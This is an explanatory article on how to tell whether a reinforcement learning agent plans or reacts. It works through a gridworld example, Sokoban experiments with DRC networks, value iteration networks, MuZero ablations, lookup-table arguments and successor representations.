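# How to test whether a reinforcement learning agent plans ahead or reacts

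## What planning, reactive and greedy mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. The agent may control a robot, play a board game or move a marker through a maze. After enough training, it often behaves as if it had foresight. In a maze, for example, it leaves the direct line to its goal well before it meets a wall and takes a detour that helps only many moves later. It may do this by working out, at that moment, where different sequences of moves would lead and picking the best. It may instead look up numbers it stored during training, or follow a learned rule of thumb that gives the right move in mazes of that sort. Researchers have devised tests to distinguish these causes. To understand the tests, readers need fixed definitions of a few words, above all "planning"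 and "greedy", which the field uses in several senses.

### States, actions, rewards and values

At each time step, the agent is in some state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The small maze below, called a "gridworld", illustrates this. Cells are written as (column, row), with row 1 at the bottom. S is the start at (1,4), G is the goal at (7,4), and # is a wall.

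```
row 7   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 5   .  .  #  #  #  .  .
row 4   S  .  .  .  #  .  G
row 3   .  .  #  #  #  .  .
row 2   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 1   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
col     1  2  3  4  5  6  7
```

The state is the agent's cell. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall or off the edge leaves it where it was. Each move gives a reward of −1 and the episode ends at the goal, so the agent earns the most by arriving in the fewest moves. Without walls, it would need 6 moves. The seven wall cells block the direct line with a pocket that is two cells deep and open to the left. The agent has to go around through row 2 or row 6, which adds two moves away from row 4 and two back, so the shortest path is 10 moves.

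A policy determines the agent's action in each state. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), allows a policy to be anything from a lookup table to an extensive computation such as a search, so an agent can have a policy whether or not it plans. A reactive policy maps the present observation directly to an action, without comparing future action sequences. An agent with memory doesn't quite fit this definition, but it may still not plan. In the general scheme in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent keeps an internal state, updates it after each action and observation, and chooses its next action from that state. Such an agent can remember which corridors it has tried without ever comparing future action sequences.

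Each reward covers only one step, so a good choice has to take later rewards into account. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward under a given policy. The optimal value, written v\*, is the value under the best possible policy. On the example grid, it is minus the length of the shortest path to the goal, so it is −10 at the start and −9 at (2,4).

Value iteration is a classical way to compute v\*. It starts from arbitrary values (zero, say), sweeps through all the states again and again, and on each sweep replaces the value of every state s by

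$$v_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',r} p(s',r \mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_k(s')\,\bigr]$$

where k counts the sweeps and p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r. The discount factor γ, at most 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. In words: the new value of a state is what the best single action would bring, if the old values of the next states were right.

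On the grid every outcome is certain and γ can be 1, so the update becomes "−1 plus the best value within one move", with the goal fixed at 0. After the first sweep every other cell is at −1. After the second, the three cells next to the goal stay at −1 and the rest fall to −2. Correct values spread outward from the goal, one step per sweep. Through the eighth sweep the four neighbours of (2,4) have the same value, so the table gives no reason to prefer one direction from there. On the ninth, (1,4) and (3,4) drop to −9 while (2,5) and (2,3) stay at −8, and the values reflect the detour for the first time. The values settle on the eleventh sweep, when the dead end at (4,4) reaches −11.

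Value iteration requires a model, which predicts the next state and reward for a given state and action. A model-free agent trains without an explicit model and estimates values from its own moves. After each move, it shifts the stored value of the action it took slightly towards the sum of the reward it received and the best stored value at the new state. Both methods produce cached values, which are estimates of future reward that the agent learned earlier and looks up when it acts.

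### Planning before acting and planning at the moment of choice

Sutton and Barto define planning as any computation that "takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy". Value iteration fits this definition, even if it is run in advance and the agent then only looks up actions in the resulting table. Many of the disputes over whether an agent plans could not be settled with so wide a definition, and the textbook divides planning into two kinds.

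Background planning improves a policy or a set of values ahead of time, without focusing on the agent's current state. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes it as planning that does not immediately improve the next decision. Decision-time planning starts when the agent reaches a state, ends when it chooses an action there, and starts over at the next state. A chess program that spends a minute on each move plans this way. Murphy calls background planning "offline" and decision-time planning "online".

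An experiment in Sutton and Barto shows that background planning can greatly speed up learning, though little of it is visible when the agent acts. Their Dyna-Q agent learns a maze of 47 cells. It records where each action led, and after every real move it makes n further updates to its stored values, using simulated moves drawn from that record. The agent took about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance with n = 0, about five with n = 5, and three with n = 50. With n = 50, as with n = 0, it chooses each move by comparing the stored values of the available actions and, apart from an occasional random move, taking the highest.

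Task performance does not distinguish the two kinds of agent either. Alver and Precup (2022), in *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, compared Dyna-Q, a background planner, with a decision-time method that simulates episodes from the current state. They matched the two algorithms in everything except how they plan, and proved that the two agents get the same reward once both their models are good enough for planning to yield an optimal policy. For versions with neural networks, they expected the decision-time planner to do as well or better, and illustrative experiments supported this. They reasoned that simulated experience from a half-trained model can do lasting damage to a background planner's stored values, whereas a decision-time planner discards its simulations after using them to pick an action. Any such advantage is only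 a difference of degree, so an agent's score would not show which kind it is.

Research on whether trained networks plan uses "planning" in the decision-time sense, which means choosing the present action by forming possible future action sequences and evaluating their predicted consequences. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) state that they use this sense in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They drop the older requirement of an explicit model, as long as the agent predicts the consequences of future actions by some means.

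Planning is distinct from both a plan and search. A plan is a sequence of future actions that the agent represents, regardless of how it produced that sequence. Search means generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting among them. An agent could in principle have a plan without having searched, if training had taught it to produce whole routes immediately.

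### Two senses of greedy

A greedy policy takes the action that scores best one step ahead, but this definition doesn't specify what the score measures. Sutton and Barto point out that computer scientists use "greedy" for any procedure that chooses on "local or immediate considerations" and may therefore lose access to something better later. But they also show that a greedy policy is optimal when the score comes from the optimal value function.

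The first agent is greedy for distance, which is the number of moves it would take to reach the goal if there were no walls. At the start this distance is 6. A move right lowers it to 5 and a move up or down raises it to 7, so the agent goes right to (2,4).

| Move from (2,4) | New cell | Distance ignoring walls | Moves actually needed from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (3,4) | 4 | 10 |
| Up | (2,5) | 6 | 8 |
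| Down | (2,3) | 6 | 8 |
| Left | (1,4) | 6 | 10 |

The agent moves right twice more, into the pocket and then to (4,4), where the distance is 3. Walls block every move except the one back to (3,4), which raises the distance to 4, so an agent that accepts only moves that reduce the distance stays at (4,4). If the rules force it to move, it steps back to (3,4), returns to (4,4) because the distance there is smaller, and repeats this forever.

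Final distance to the goal can make a greedy policy look better than it is. The experiments in *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2019) include a square room with a U-shaped wall in the middle, where a greedy policy can easily reduce its final distance by heading straight for the goal. The paper therefore counts a run as a success only if the agent ends on the correct side of the wall and close to the goal. Rewarding an agent for being near the goal can cause a similar problem during training. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) explains that training can get stuck on a policy that ends at a nearby dead end, because the agent may have to move away from the goal before it can reach it.

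If the agent uses the optimal values as its score and nothing else changes, it still compares only the cells one move away. At (2,4) it finds −8 above and below and −10 to the left and right, so it moves up or down. From there it reaches the goal in the minimum number of moves. It never considers a sequence of two moves, because the values already account for the consequences of all later behaviour. If the agent stores a value for each action in each state, it doesn't even need to predict the next cell. At (2,4) it reads −9 for up and −11 for right. Sutton and Barto describe such a table as a cache of the results of every one-step search.

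"Greedy" can therefore describe both an optimal policy and one that leads the agent to starve in a dead end. The term needs to be used with the name of the score, as in "distance-greedy" or "greedy on learned value". Most trained agents fall between these extremes because their learned values are approximately right in states they have visited often and may be badly wrong elsewhere.

A diagnostic cell is a position where the competing explanations predict different moves. In this grid, (2,4) is diagnostic because a distance-greedy agent moves right from there, while every shortest path turns up or down. Seeing the agent move right from (1,4) doesn't distinguish the two explanations. A distance-greedy agent makes that move, but a planner may too, because 9 moves remain from (2,4) and the move therefore lies on a shortest path.

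A turn at (2,4) rules out only distance greed. An agent with accurate cached values also turns there, and agents with other kinds of stored knowledge may too. One kind is a learned heuristic, a rule acquired in training that gives good actions in familiar kinds of layout without search, such as "go round anything shaped like a cup". Another is a successor representation, a stored table of how often each state will follow from each other state. To distinguish these agents from one that plans, an experimenter has to make a change that the stored knowledge does not yet reflect, such as moving a wall.

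### How far ahead a search has to look

Greedy choice and search differ by degree. Heuristic search, the classical form of decision-time planning, builds a tree of possible continuations from the current state, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and passes the best scores back to the current state to choose a move. Sutton and Barto treat this as the greedy policy extended beyond a single step, and they call the one-step comparison of predicted states an almost degenerate example of decision-time planning. In testing agents, the claim that an agent plans becomes interesting when the agent compares sequences of several moves.

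A search that starts at (2,4) and scores each position by its distance to the goal, ignoring walls, must look seven moves ahead to reliably avoid the dead end. Two moves ahead, it finds the end of the pocket, at distance 3. The route over the top runs through (2,5), (2,6), (3,6), (4,6), (5,6) and (6,6), at distances 6, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, so after six moves it only matches the pocket. The seventh move, to (6,5) or (7,6), brings the distance to 2. A search of three, four or five moves therefore sends the agent into the dead end, just as one-step greed does, and with six moves the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties. An agent already at (4,4) would need to search nine moves ahead to see the benefit of leaving.

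With v\* as the score, searching one move ahead is enough. The depth a search needs therefore depends on both the maze and the score at the tips, and an agent with decent but imperfect learned values might need only two or three moves. Strong game programs have long combined search with learned values. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned its values by playing against itself, also searched a few steps ahead; in Sutton and Barto's account, deeper search gave better moves but took longer. An outside observer therefore can't tell from a correct turn at (2,4) how far the agent searched, because the turn could come from seven steps of search on a crude score, two on a better one, or none on a perfect one.

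Some searches need no score. Breadth-first search visits all cells one move from the start, then all unvisited cells one move from those, and so on until it reaches the goal. It visits no cell twice, so it avoids most of the work of trying every sequence of moves. The example grid has only 42 open cells, but there are 4⁷ = 16,384 sequences of seven moves. The search proceeds on that grid as follows.

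- Layer 1 holds (1,5), (2,4) and (1,3).
- Layer 2 holds five cells, among them (3,4), the mouth of the pocket.
- Layer 3 also holds five, among them (4,4). That cell has no unvisited neighbour, so the branch through the pocket ends there.
- Layers 4 to 7 hold four cells each, two above the walls and two below, as the search works its way past.
- Layer 8 holds six cells, including (6,5) and (6,3) behind the pocket, and layer 9 holds five.
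- Layer 10 holds the goal, the last of the 42 open cells.

If the program records the previous cell when it first reaches each new one, it can trace the path back from the goal to get a complete plan of 10 moves. The goal's layer number is the length of the shortest path, so no plan can be shorter.

A\* (pronounced "A star") explores cells in a different order. It always explores next from the cell with the lowest total of moves made so far plus estimated moves still to come. The estimate can be the distance to the goal ignoring walls. Because this never exceeds the true number of moves remaining, A\* still returns a shortest path. On the grid, the cells (1,4), (2,4), (3,4) and (4,4) all have a total of 6, so A\* explores the pocket first, along the same route as the distance-greedy agent. When it runs out of cells with a total of 6, it turns to those with totals of 8 and 10, which lead round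 the walls. Every cell in rows 1 and 7 has a total of 12, and A\* reaches the goal without exploring onward from any of them. Exploring the dead end takes a little computation, but the agent itself never has to enter it.

### Sokoban

The best-known experiments on planning in trained networks use Sokoban, a harder grid puzzle. The agent moves around walls and must push boxes onto marked target cells. When it moves into a box's cell, the box slides one cell in the same direction if the cell beyond is free. The agent can push boxes but cannot pull them. In the version that Bush and colleagues study, the board is 8×8 with four boxes and four targets, the agent sees the whole board, and nothing happens by chance.

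Some mistakes in Sokoban are permanent because the agent cannot pull boxes. Suppose the example grid is a Sokoban level with the agent at (1,4), one box at (2,4), and the box's target at the goal cell (7,4). The level can be solved in nine pushes by way of row 6 or row 2. Only a push to the right, into the mouth of the pocket at (3,4), immediately brings the box nearer its target, but that push makes the level unsolvable. To push the box back out, the agent would have to stand behind it at (4,4), and the box now blocks the only way in. In the plain maze, an agent that enters the pocket by mistake can walk out again, and even random wandering will eventually bring it to the goal.

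Irreversible moves matter for the study of planning because an agent that can undo its errors may succeed through persistence. In Sokoban, the agent has to avoid a bad push before its consequences appear. The order of pushes also matters, since a box already on its target may block the route to another. Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the board. The theorem concerns boards of any size, but on an 8×8 board four boxes and an agent have at most about 38 million arrangements, which an ordinary search program can handle.

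Levels also differ in their walls, so a table of values for the cells of one level is useless on the next. A network that solves levels it has never seen must compute its moves from each level's layout. It could do this by searching or by applying many learned heuristics, such as never pushing a box into a corner that is not a target.

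## The case for judging planning by behaviour

Since search and learned heuristics can produce the same moves in Sokoban, one response is to ignore the network's internals and count an agent as a planner if it acts with foresight. Guez, Mirza and colleagues argued for this approach in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) and built an agent to test it. The agent had no explicit model of its environment and no search program, yet it learned to solve 99% of a set of Sokoban levels it had not seen in training.

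### The argument from imitation

Many definitions of planning require an agent to look ahead explicitly, by running a model forward to see where its actions might lead. Guez and colleagues object that these definitions emphasise the mechanism over its effect, which is foresight. They imagine a deep network that has learned from examples to copy a planner in a difficult domain with almost no errors. A definition that requires explicit lookahead might exclude this network, even though it behaves almost identically to the planner. Guez and colleagues propose instead to measure planning "as a property of the agent's interactions".

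Judging planning by behaviour makes practical sense. People who work with the agent want to know what it will do on the next problem, and the copy supports nearly the same predictions as the original. Defining planning by mechanism also requires a list of the mechanisms that count. Training might produce a method that isn't in any textbook, and a list containing only tree search and value iteration would miss it.

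The copy may be nearly perfect only on some levels, though. A network that learned from levels with four boxes might match the planner on those and fail on levels with seven. The behavioural view can accept this, since a test with seven boxes would expose the difference, but the view is then only as reliable as its tests. Guez and colleagues name three things that an agent should be able to do if it plans effectively.

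- It should generalise across a combinatorial space, meaning one with far too many situations to learn one by one. A network will struggle to learn the value of every chess position, whereas a planner can work out the value of the position in front of it by searching from there.
- It should learn from relatively little data, because the rules of chess are easier to learn than the values of all its positions.
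- It should do better with more time to think, especially where mistakes are irreversible. The trained networks did solve about 5% more of the harder Sokoban levels when they got extra computation before the first move.

To infer planning from these signs, one must also assume that an agent without planning would not show them.

### The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM

Guez and colleagues built an agent called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a standard network component that uses learned gates to update its memory at each step. In a ConvLSTM, the memory is a grid that matches the board, and the network updates each square by convolution, applying the same small set of weights to every square and its eight neighbours. DRC(D,N) stacks D of these layers and runs the whole stack N times before each action. Each run is called a "tick". Most of the experiments use DRC(3,3).

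1. A few convolutional layers, together called the encoder, turn the picture of the board into a grid of numbers.
2. The first ConvLSTM layer updates its memory, using the encoded picture, its own memory and output from the previous tick, and the previous output of the top layer.
3. The second layer does the same with the new output of the first layer, and the third with the new output of the second. This completes one tick.
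4. The stack runs twice more with the same weights and the same encoded picture. The memories change although nothing on the board has moved.
5. A small fully connected network reads the final output of the third layer, along with the encoded picture, and produces a probability for each action and an estimate of the value of the state.
6. The agent acts, and the memories carry over to the next time step.

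The recurrent state is everything that passes from one tick to the next. In layer d at tick n it consists of a cell state c, which is the memory proper, and an output h:

$$c_d^n = f_d^n \odot c_d^{n-1} + i_d^n \odot \tilde c_d^n, \qquad h_d^n = o_d^n \odot \tanh(c_d^n)$$

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry. The gates f, i and o hold numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new content c̃ to write, and how much of the result to output, respectively. The network computes the gates and c̃ by convolving the inputs in steps 2 and 3.

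Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, rebuilt the agent and described its memory in detail. Each of the three layers holds 32 numbers in c and 32 in h for every square, for a total of 192 numbers per square. The design doesn't label any of them as a future move or as the value of a cell. Because a convolution reaches only neighbouring squares, the nine layer updates before an action can carry information roughly nine squares across the board. Each layer also receives a summary of its previous output over the whole board, so some information travels faster.

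Training is model-free. The algorithm makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than the value estimate predicted, and less likely otherwise. If the network plans, it learned to do so from reward alone.

### Building the planning in

Value iteration networks take the opposite approach. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) noticed in *Value Iteration Networks* that one sweep of value iteration has the same form as two ordinary network operations, a convolution followed by a maximum. The convolution adds up the values of neighbouring cells, weighted by the chance of reaching them, and produces one grid for each action. The maximum over those grids gives the value of the best action in each cell. The network repeats these two operations K times, each time on the new grid of values, to imitate K sweeps. It then feeds the action values at the agent's own cell to a small reactive policy.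 Designers fix this structure in advance, and training fills in the rewards and the transition weights.

Because values spread only one cell per sweep, K has to grow with the map. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Tamar and colleagues used 10 repetitions on 8×8 maps and 20 on 16×16 maps. The transition weights are the same at every cell, so a wall cannot block a move inside the network's calculation, and the network has to learn to penalise walls instead. On the example grid, the straight line from start to goal crosses a single wall cell, (5,4), and saves four moves over the real path, so the learned penalty for that cell has to outweigh the four moves saved. In the trained networks that Tamar and colleagues inspected, the learned reward was strongly negative at obstacles and positive at the goal, and the values rose along routes around the obstacles. But in *Towards real-world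 navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021), value iteration networks did not completely learn to rule out impossible moves, and they often got stuck at local peaks or dips in the value map.

Tamar and colleagues compared their value iteration network with a reactive convolutional network on new maps, after training both to imitate shortest paths. The value iteration network reached the goal on 99.6% of 8×8 maps, 99.3% of 16×16 maps and 97% of 28×28 maps, compared with 97.9%, 87.6% and 74.2% for the reactive network. The reactive network nearly matched the planner on small maps, and the difference became large only on bigger maps, where paths were longer.

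A second reactive network in the same experiment shows why the choice of behavioural measure matters. On the 28×28 maps it predicted individual moves slightly better than the value iteration network, with an error of 0.09 against 0.11, so a test that scored agents by the share of correct moves would have ranked it first. But it completed only 76.6% of the routes, because its mistakes came at points where they ruined the whole route.

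### Performance on new layouts

Guez and colleagues ran both designs on their own tasks. The first was a 32×32 grid containing 12 to 24 square obstacles, which had sides of two to ten cells and could overlap. The start, goal and obstacles changed every episode, and stepping on an obstacle ended the episode in failure. The second task was Sokoban, with levels from an "unfiltered" set, which nobody had screened for difficulty.

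The comparison included several other networks. A ResNet is a deep convolutional network in which each block adds its output to its input. It has no memory between time steps. I2A simulates 15 moves with a learned model of the environment and feeds the results to its policy. ATreeC is structured like a small search tree. The flat LSTM has as many layers and ticks as DRC(3,3) but does not store its memory as a grid. The table gives the percentage of levels solved at an early and a late point in training.

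| Network | Grid, 1 million steps | Grid, 10 million steps | Sokoban, 20 million steps | Sokoban, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 30 | 99 | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet | – | – | 14 | 96 |
| Plain convolutional network | 3 | 90 | 25 | 92 |
| I2A | – | – | 21 | 84 |
| Flat LSTM | – | – | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC | – | – | 1 | 57 |
| Value iteration network | 80 | 97 | 12 | 56 |

The value iteration network learned fastest on the grid, as expected of a design that fits the task, but the DRC later overtook it. In Sokoban, the value iteration network came last. Its value map has one entry per square of the board, whereas a state in Sokoban includes the positions of all the boxes, so this result shows a poor fit between design and task more than a weakness of value iteration itself. Even so, all three networks with a built-in planning structure (I2A, ATreeC and the value iteration network)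 scored below a plain convolutional network.

The DRC also generalised to levels with more boxes than it was trained on. After training on levels with four boxes, DRC(3,3) had a success rate only 3.5% lower on levels with seven boxes and a board of the same size. The drop was 18.5% for the smaller DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, and I2A's developers had reported a drop of 34% for their agent.

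### Learning from few levels

For the second criterion, Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 Sokoban levels and tested them on new ones. A network that memorises its training levels should do much worse on new ones. With 10,000 training levels, the gap between training and test performance was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1). The larger network overfitted less, although one might expect its size to make it overfit more. The same pattern appeared in Boxworld, a puzzle about collecting coloured keys in the right order, and when the networks learned Sokoban by imitating an expert.

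When trained on only 1,000 levels, the networks solved a smaller share even of those levels. Guez and colleagues suspect that a large set helps because it contains some easy levels, which give an untrained network its first successes.

"Little data" here means few different levels, because the agents replayed the same levels many times. The experiment compared two sizes of DRC and left out the ResNet, so we can't tell from it whether a network without recurrence would have generalised worse. Something other than planning could also explain the result. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every square, so once it has learned to avoid pushing boxes into one kind of corner, it can use that rule on any board.

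Reusing weights from one repetition to the next also helps. Tamar and colleagues gave a value iteration network separate weights for each of its K repetitions, without changing its depth. When trained on a fifth of the data, the network succeeded on 98.2% of 16×16 maps with shared weights and 91.9% with separate weights. The repeated step in this network was a planning step, but sharing weights would leave fewer to learn whatever the step computed.

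### What high scores leave open

The Sokoban scores are all high and close together. The ResNet solved 96% of unfiltered levels and the plain convolutional network solved 92%, though neither carries information from one time step to the next. In describing how they made harder levels, Guez and colleagues report training a DRC(1,1) whose memory they reset at every time step, which left it with only the current observation and one pass through one ConvLSTM layer. It solved about 95% of the easy levels. A network this small has little capacity to compare sequences of moves, and by the usual definition it is a reactive policy. A score above 90% on these levels is therefore weak evidence of planning.

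These results don't show that the ResNet relies on heuristics, because a deep network could carry out a repeated computation across its layers within one time step, as Guez and colleagues point out. The scores are compatible with planning in both networks, in one of them or in neither. Tamar and colleagues had already conceded in a footnote that a reactive policy could in principle match the optimal policy on every task, given enough capacity and training data that covered every configuration, though they thought this would take too many resources in practice. The Sokoban results at a billion steps suggest that a network can come close to that performance.

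Scores differ more on harder levels. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) and a ResNet on unfiltered levels for a billion steps. On new unfiltered levels, the DRC(3,3) scored 99.2% and the ResNet 95.4%. On "medium" levels, which the DRC(1,1) without memory had failed to solve in ten attempts, they scored 70.4% and 50.0%. This lead of about 20 points looks like better evidence that the networks differ in kind than the lead of about 4 points on unfiltered levels.

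However, most of that lead may reflect how far each network had progressed in training. The DRC solved 97.9% of the unfiltered levels after 500 million steps, and the ResNet reached the same figure after two billion. At those points, the DRC solved 66.6% of the medium levels and the ResNet 59.4%, so the lead had shrunk to about 7 percentage points. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that networks with similar scores on easy levels tended to have similar scores on hard ones, regardless of design.

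### A planner with its search switched off

Researchers know that MuZero, a DeepMind agent, searches, because its programmers wrote the search. MuZero learns a model of its environment and, before each move, uses that model to build a tree of possible continuations. A learned policy guides which moves the search explores, and learned values score the positions it reaches. The policy is trained to imitate the search's choices, so it is close to the imitator in the thought experiment, and researchers can test the policy alone by switching off the search.

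Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, compared versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board and simulated robot control. They scaled the scores so that full MuZero was at 100% and an untrained policy at 0%. An agent that used search throughout training but acted without it in the test had a median score of 90.3%. When training used only one-step lookahead, the median was 46.7%. Search mattered a great deal, but mostly during training. Search during the test helped strongly only in Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. For most of these tasks, an observer could hardly tell from the final score whether the agent was planning when it chose its actions.

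Hamrick and colleagues also tested the link between planning and generalisation. They trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a small version of the arcade game, and then tested it in new mazes. With its learned model, more search improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulated continuations per move, after which performance fell sharply. Replacing the learned model with the game's own simulator, which made every predicted move correct, helped more, particularly for agents that had seen few mazes. But the scores levelled off well below those of an agent trained directly on the test mazes.

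Part of the problem was the learned values, which are least reliable in positions that the agent's own policy rarely visits. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which explores unpromising moves as readily as good ones, performance collapsed even with the perfect simulator. In Sokoban, the agent would have done much better by following its policy without searching. They concluded that planning alone is not enough for strong generalisation, and that if the policy and values do generalise, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model at all.

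For the first criterion, performance on new layouts is unreliable evidence of planning, because an agent can plan before every move and still do badly, or do well because it learned good rules.

### The best reply

A defender of the behavioural view can answer that Guez and colleagues described what an *effective* planner does. In an unfamiliar maze, MuZero searches with poor value estimates, so it plans badly, and its behaviour correctly shows that. This answer is fair, but the criteria then measure how well an agent copes with new problems, and a low score no longer shows that the agent isn't planning.

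The better reply is that the tests were too easy. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular environments, perhaps including Sokoban, do not fully test sophisticated reasoning. On hard enough problems, explicit search still improves results. On the hardest Sokoban set, Guez and colleagues found that a DRC(9,1) solved 80% of levels in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a DRC(1,1) solved 94% in 10 hours. Difficulty may not be the main thing to vary, though. Tamar and colleagues trained agents to find a page on a children's version of Wikipedia by following links. From the top of the site, where each category name points towards the target, a reactive policy succeeded on 1,025 of 2,000 searches and a value iteration network on 1,030. From a random page, where the agent may first have to go back up and enter another branch, the reactive policy succeeded on 304 of 4,000 searches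 and the value iteration network on 346. Both did badly, but a difference appeared when the nearest clue could mislead. An experimenter can target such cases by testing agents at diagnostic cells.

This seems right as advice about tests, but it doesn't support the original conclusion. Guez and colleagues suggested that their networks "learn an algorithm for approximate planning", which is a claim about what happens inside the networks, and Taufeeque and colleagues complain that the earlier work never defined precisely what planning internally means. The thought experiment also doesn't mean we must choose between explicit lookahead and behaviour alone, because the definition that Bush and colleagues use does not require an explicit model. Under that definition, an imitator would count as a planner if it compared routes internally but not if it applied a large stock of rules, even if it made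 the same moves on every test level either way.

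## The case that stored values and learned rules can pass for planning

No finite set of test results can prove that an agent compares routes before it moves, because a lookup table could produce the same results. Suppose an experimenter runs an agent through some mazes and records in a table, at every step, everything the agent has observed in that maze so far and the action it takes next. The experimenter then builds a second agent that looks up its own history in the table and takes the action listed there. In each maze, both agents start with the same observation, so the second agent takes the same action as the first. If nothing happens by chance, that action leads to the same next observation, so the next action also matches, and so on to the last step. The second agent therefore passes every test that the first one passed without ever considering a future move.

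The table lists whole histories because an agent with memory may act differently when it sees the same thing twice. The table can also list probabilities for an agent that acts partly at random, and delays if the test measures thinking time.

The philosopher Ned Block made the same argument about conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and answers by finding one that begins with the words typed so far and giving its next line. The machine could pass for a person, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

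The usual objection is that the table would be impossibly large. On the example grid, with the start and goal fixed, each of the other 47 cells can be open or a wall, which gives 2⁴⁷ layouts, or about 141 trillion. The Sokoban networks trained for about a billion steps, and even an agent that met a new layout at every one of those steps would see fewer than one in 100,000 of the possible layouts. Block answered that his argument concerned the concept of intelligence, so the machine only had to be possible. An experimenter with a trained network wants to know what most likely causes that network's behaviour. If the network succeeds on layouts drawn at random, a memorised table is not a serious candidate.

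That reply rules out memorising, but it doesn't show that the agent plans, because a general rule that fits in a few lines of code can cover all 141 trillion layouts.

### Rules that need no map

Wall following is the classic example. The agent heads straight for the goal until a wall stops it, then follows the wall, keeping it on its right. It senses only the neighbouring cells. It also needs a rule for leaving the wall, because the seven wall cells on the example grid form a free-standing block that it would otherwise circle forever. One such rule is to leave when it reaches row 4 (the straight line from start to goal) at a cell nearer the goal than the one where it first hit the wall.

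On the example grid, this agent walks into the pocket and stops at (4,4). Keeping the wall on its right, it walks back out to (2,4), up to (2,6), along row 6 to (6,6), and down to (6,4). It is now back on row 4, one cell from the goal, so it stops following the wall and steps right. The trip takes 14 moves, four more than the shortest path. The distance-greedy agent never reaches the goal. Roboticists call such rules "bug algorithms", and an agent using one would score the same as a planner on a test that counts only arrivals.

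An experimenter watching the route would see the wall follower enter the pocket. But an agent that sees the whole board can avoid the pocket by adding one local rule. It treats any open cell with three blocked sides as a wall, except the start and goal, and repeats this until nothing changes. The first pass fills in (4,4), which has walls above, below and to the right. The second fills in (3,4), which removes the pocket. The agent now walks to (2,4), finds its way blocked, turns upward and follows the wall round to the goal. It takes 10 moves, the fewest possible, without ever comparing routes. Updating each cell requires information only from that cell and its four neighbours, the kind of operation that convolutional networks perform well.

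This agent also responds immediately to some wall changes. If the experimenter removes the wall at (5,4), the cell at (4,4) has only two blocked sides, so the rule no longer fills it in, and the agent walks straight through to the goal in six moves. A test that only opened the back of the pocket would not distinguish this agent from a planner.

The rule fails in wider spaces. Suppose the experimenter adds walls at (5,6) and (5,7), which block the route round the top. The agent still turns upward at (2,4), because a right-handed wall follower always turns that way, and it walks into a dead end two cells wide. No cell there has three blocked sides, so the rule fills in nothing. The agent has to follow the walls back out and then follow the edge of the board all the way round. It takes 24 moves to reach the goal, while a planner would take 10 by going round the bottom.

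A sceptic can add a rule for wide dead ends and another for choosing the better side. Nobody can say in advance how many such rules training might produce in a large network. But the experimenter can choose layouts where a short list of rules gives the wrong move, and see whether the agent makes that move.

### The successor representation

An agent can also pass for a planner by storing predictions about where it will go. A successor representation is a table M with one row and one column for each state. The entry in row s and column s′ is the number of times the agent can expect to be in s′ if it starts in s and follows its usual policy π, with later visits counting for less:

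$$M^\pi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s') \,\Big|\, s_0 = s \Bigr]$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 when the agent is in s′ at time t and 0 otherwise. If R(s′) is the reward for being in s′, the value of s is the sum of all rewards, each weighted by how often the agent expects to collect it:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,s')\,R(s'), \qquad \text{or in short} \qquad V = MR$$

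The agent stores M and R separately. To choose a move, it multiplies them and goes to the neighbouring cell with the highest value. This takes one multiplication, however far away the reward is. The example grid has 42 open cells, so M has 42 × 42 = 1,764 entries.

Suppose the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and γ = 0.9. Suppose also that the agent has learned to go round through row 6 from row 4 and above, and through row 2 from lower rows. The row of M for (1,5) then contains 1 for (1,5), 0.9 for (1,6), 0.81 for (2,6), and so on along the route to 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 for the goal, nine moves away. Cells off the route get 0. Since only the goal carries a reward, the value of (1,5) is about 0.39. The value of (1,3) is the same, by the route through row 2.

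Now the goal moves to (7,2), and the agent learns this. Two entries of R change, and M stays the same. The habitual route from (1,3) passes through (7,2) after seven moves, so the value of (1,3) rises to 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. The habitual routes from (1,5) and (2,4) go over the top, so the values of those positions fall to 0. The agent therefore moves down from the start and reaches the goal in eight moves, the minimum. An agent with cached values would still head for (7,4). To an observer, the successor agent appears to have replanned, although it used only predictions it had already stored.

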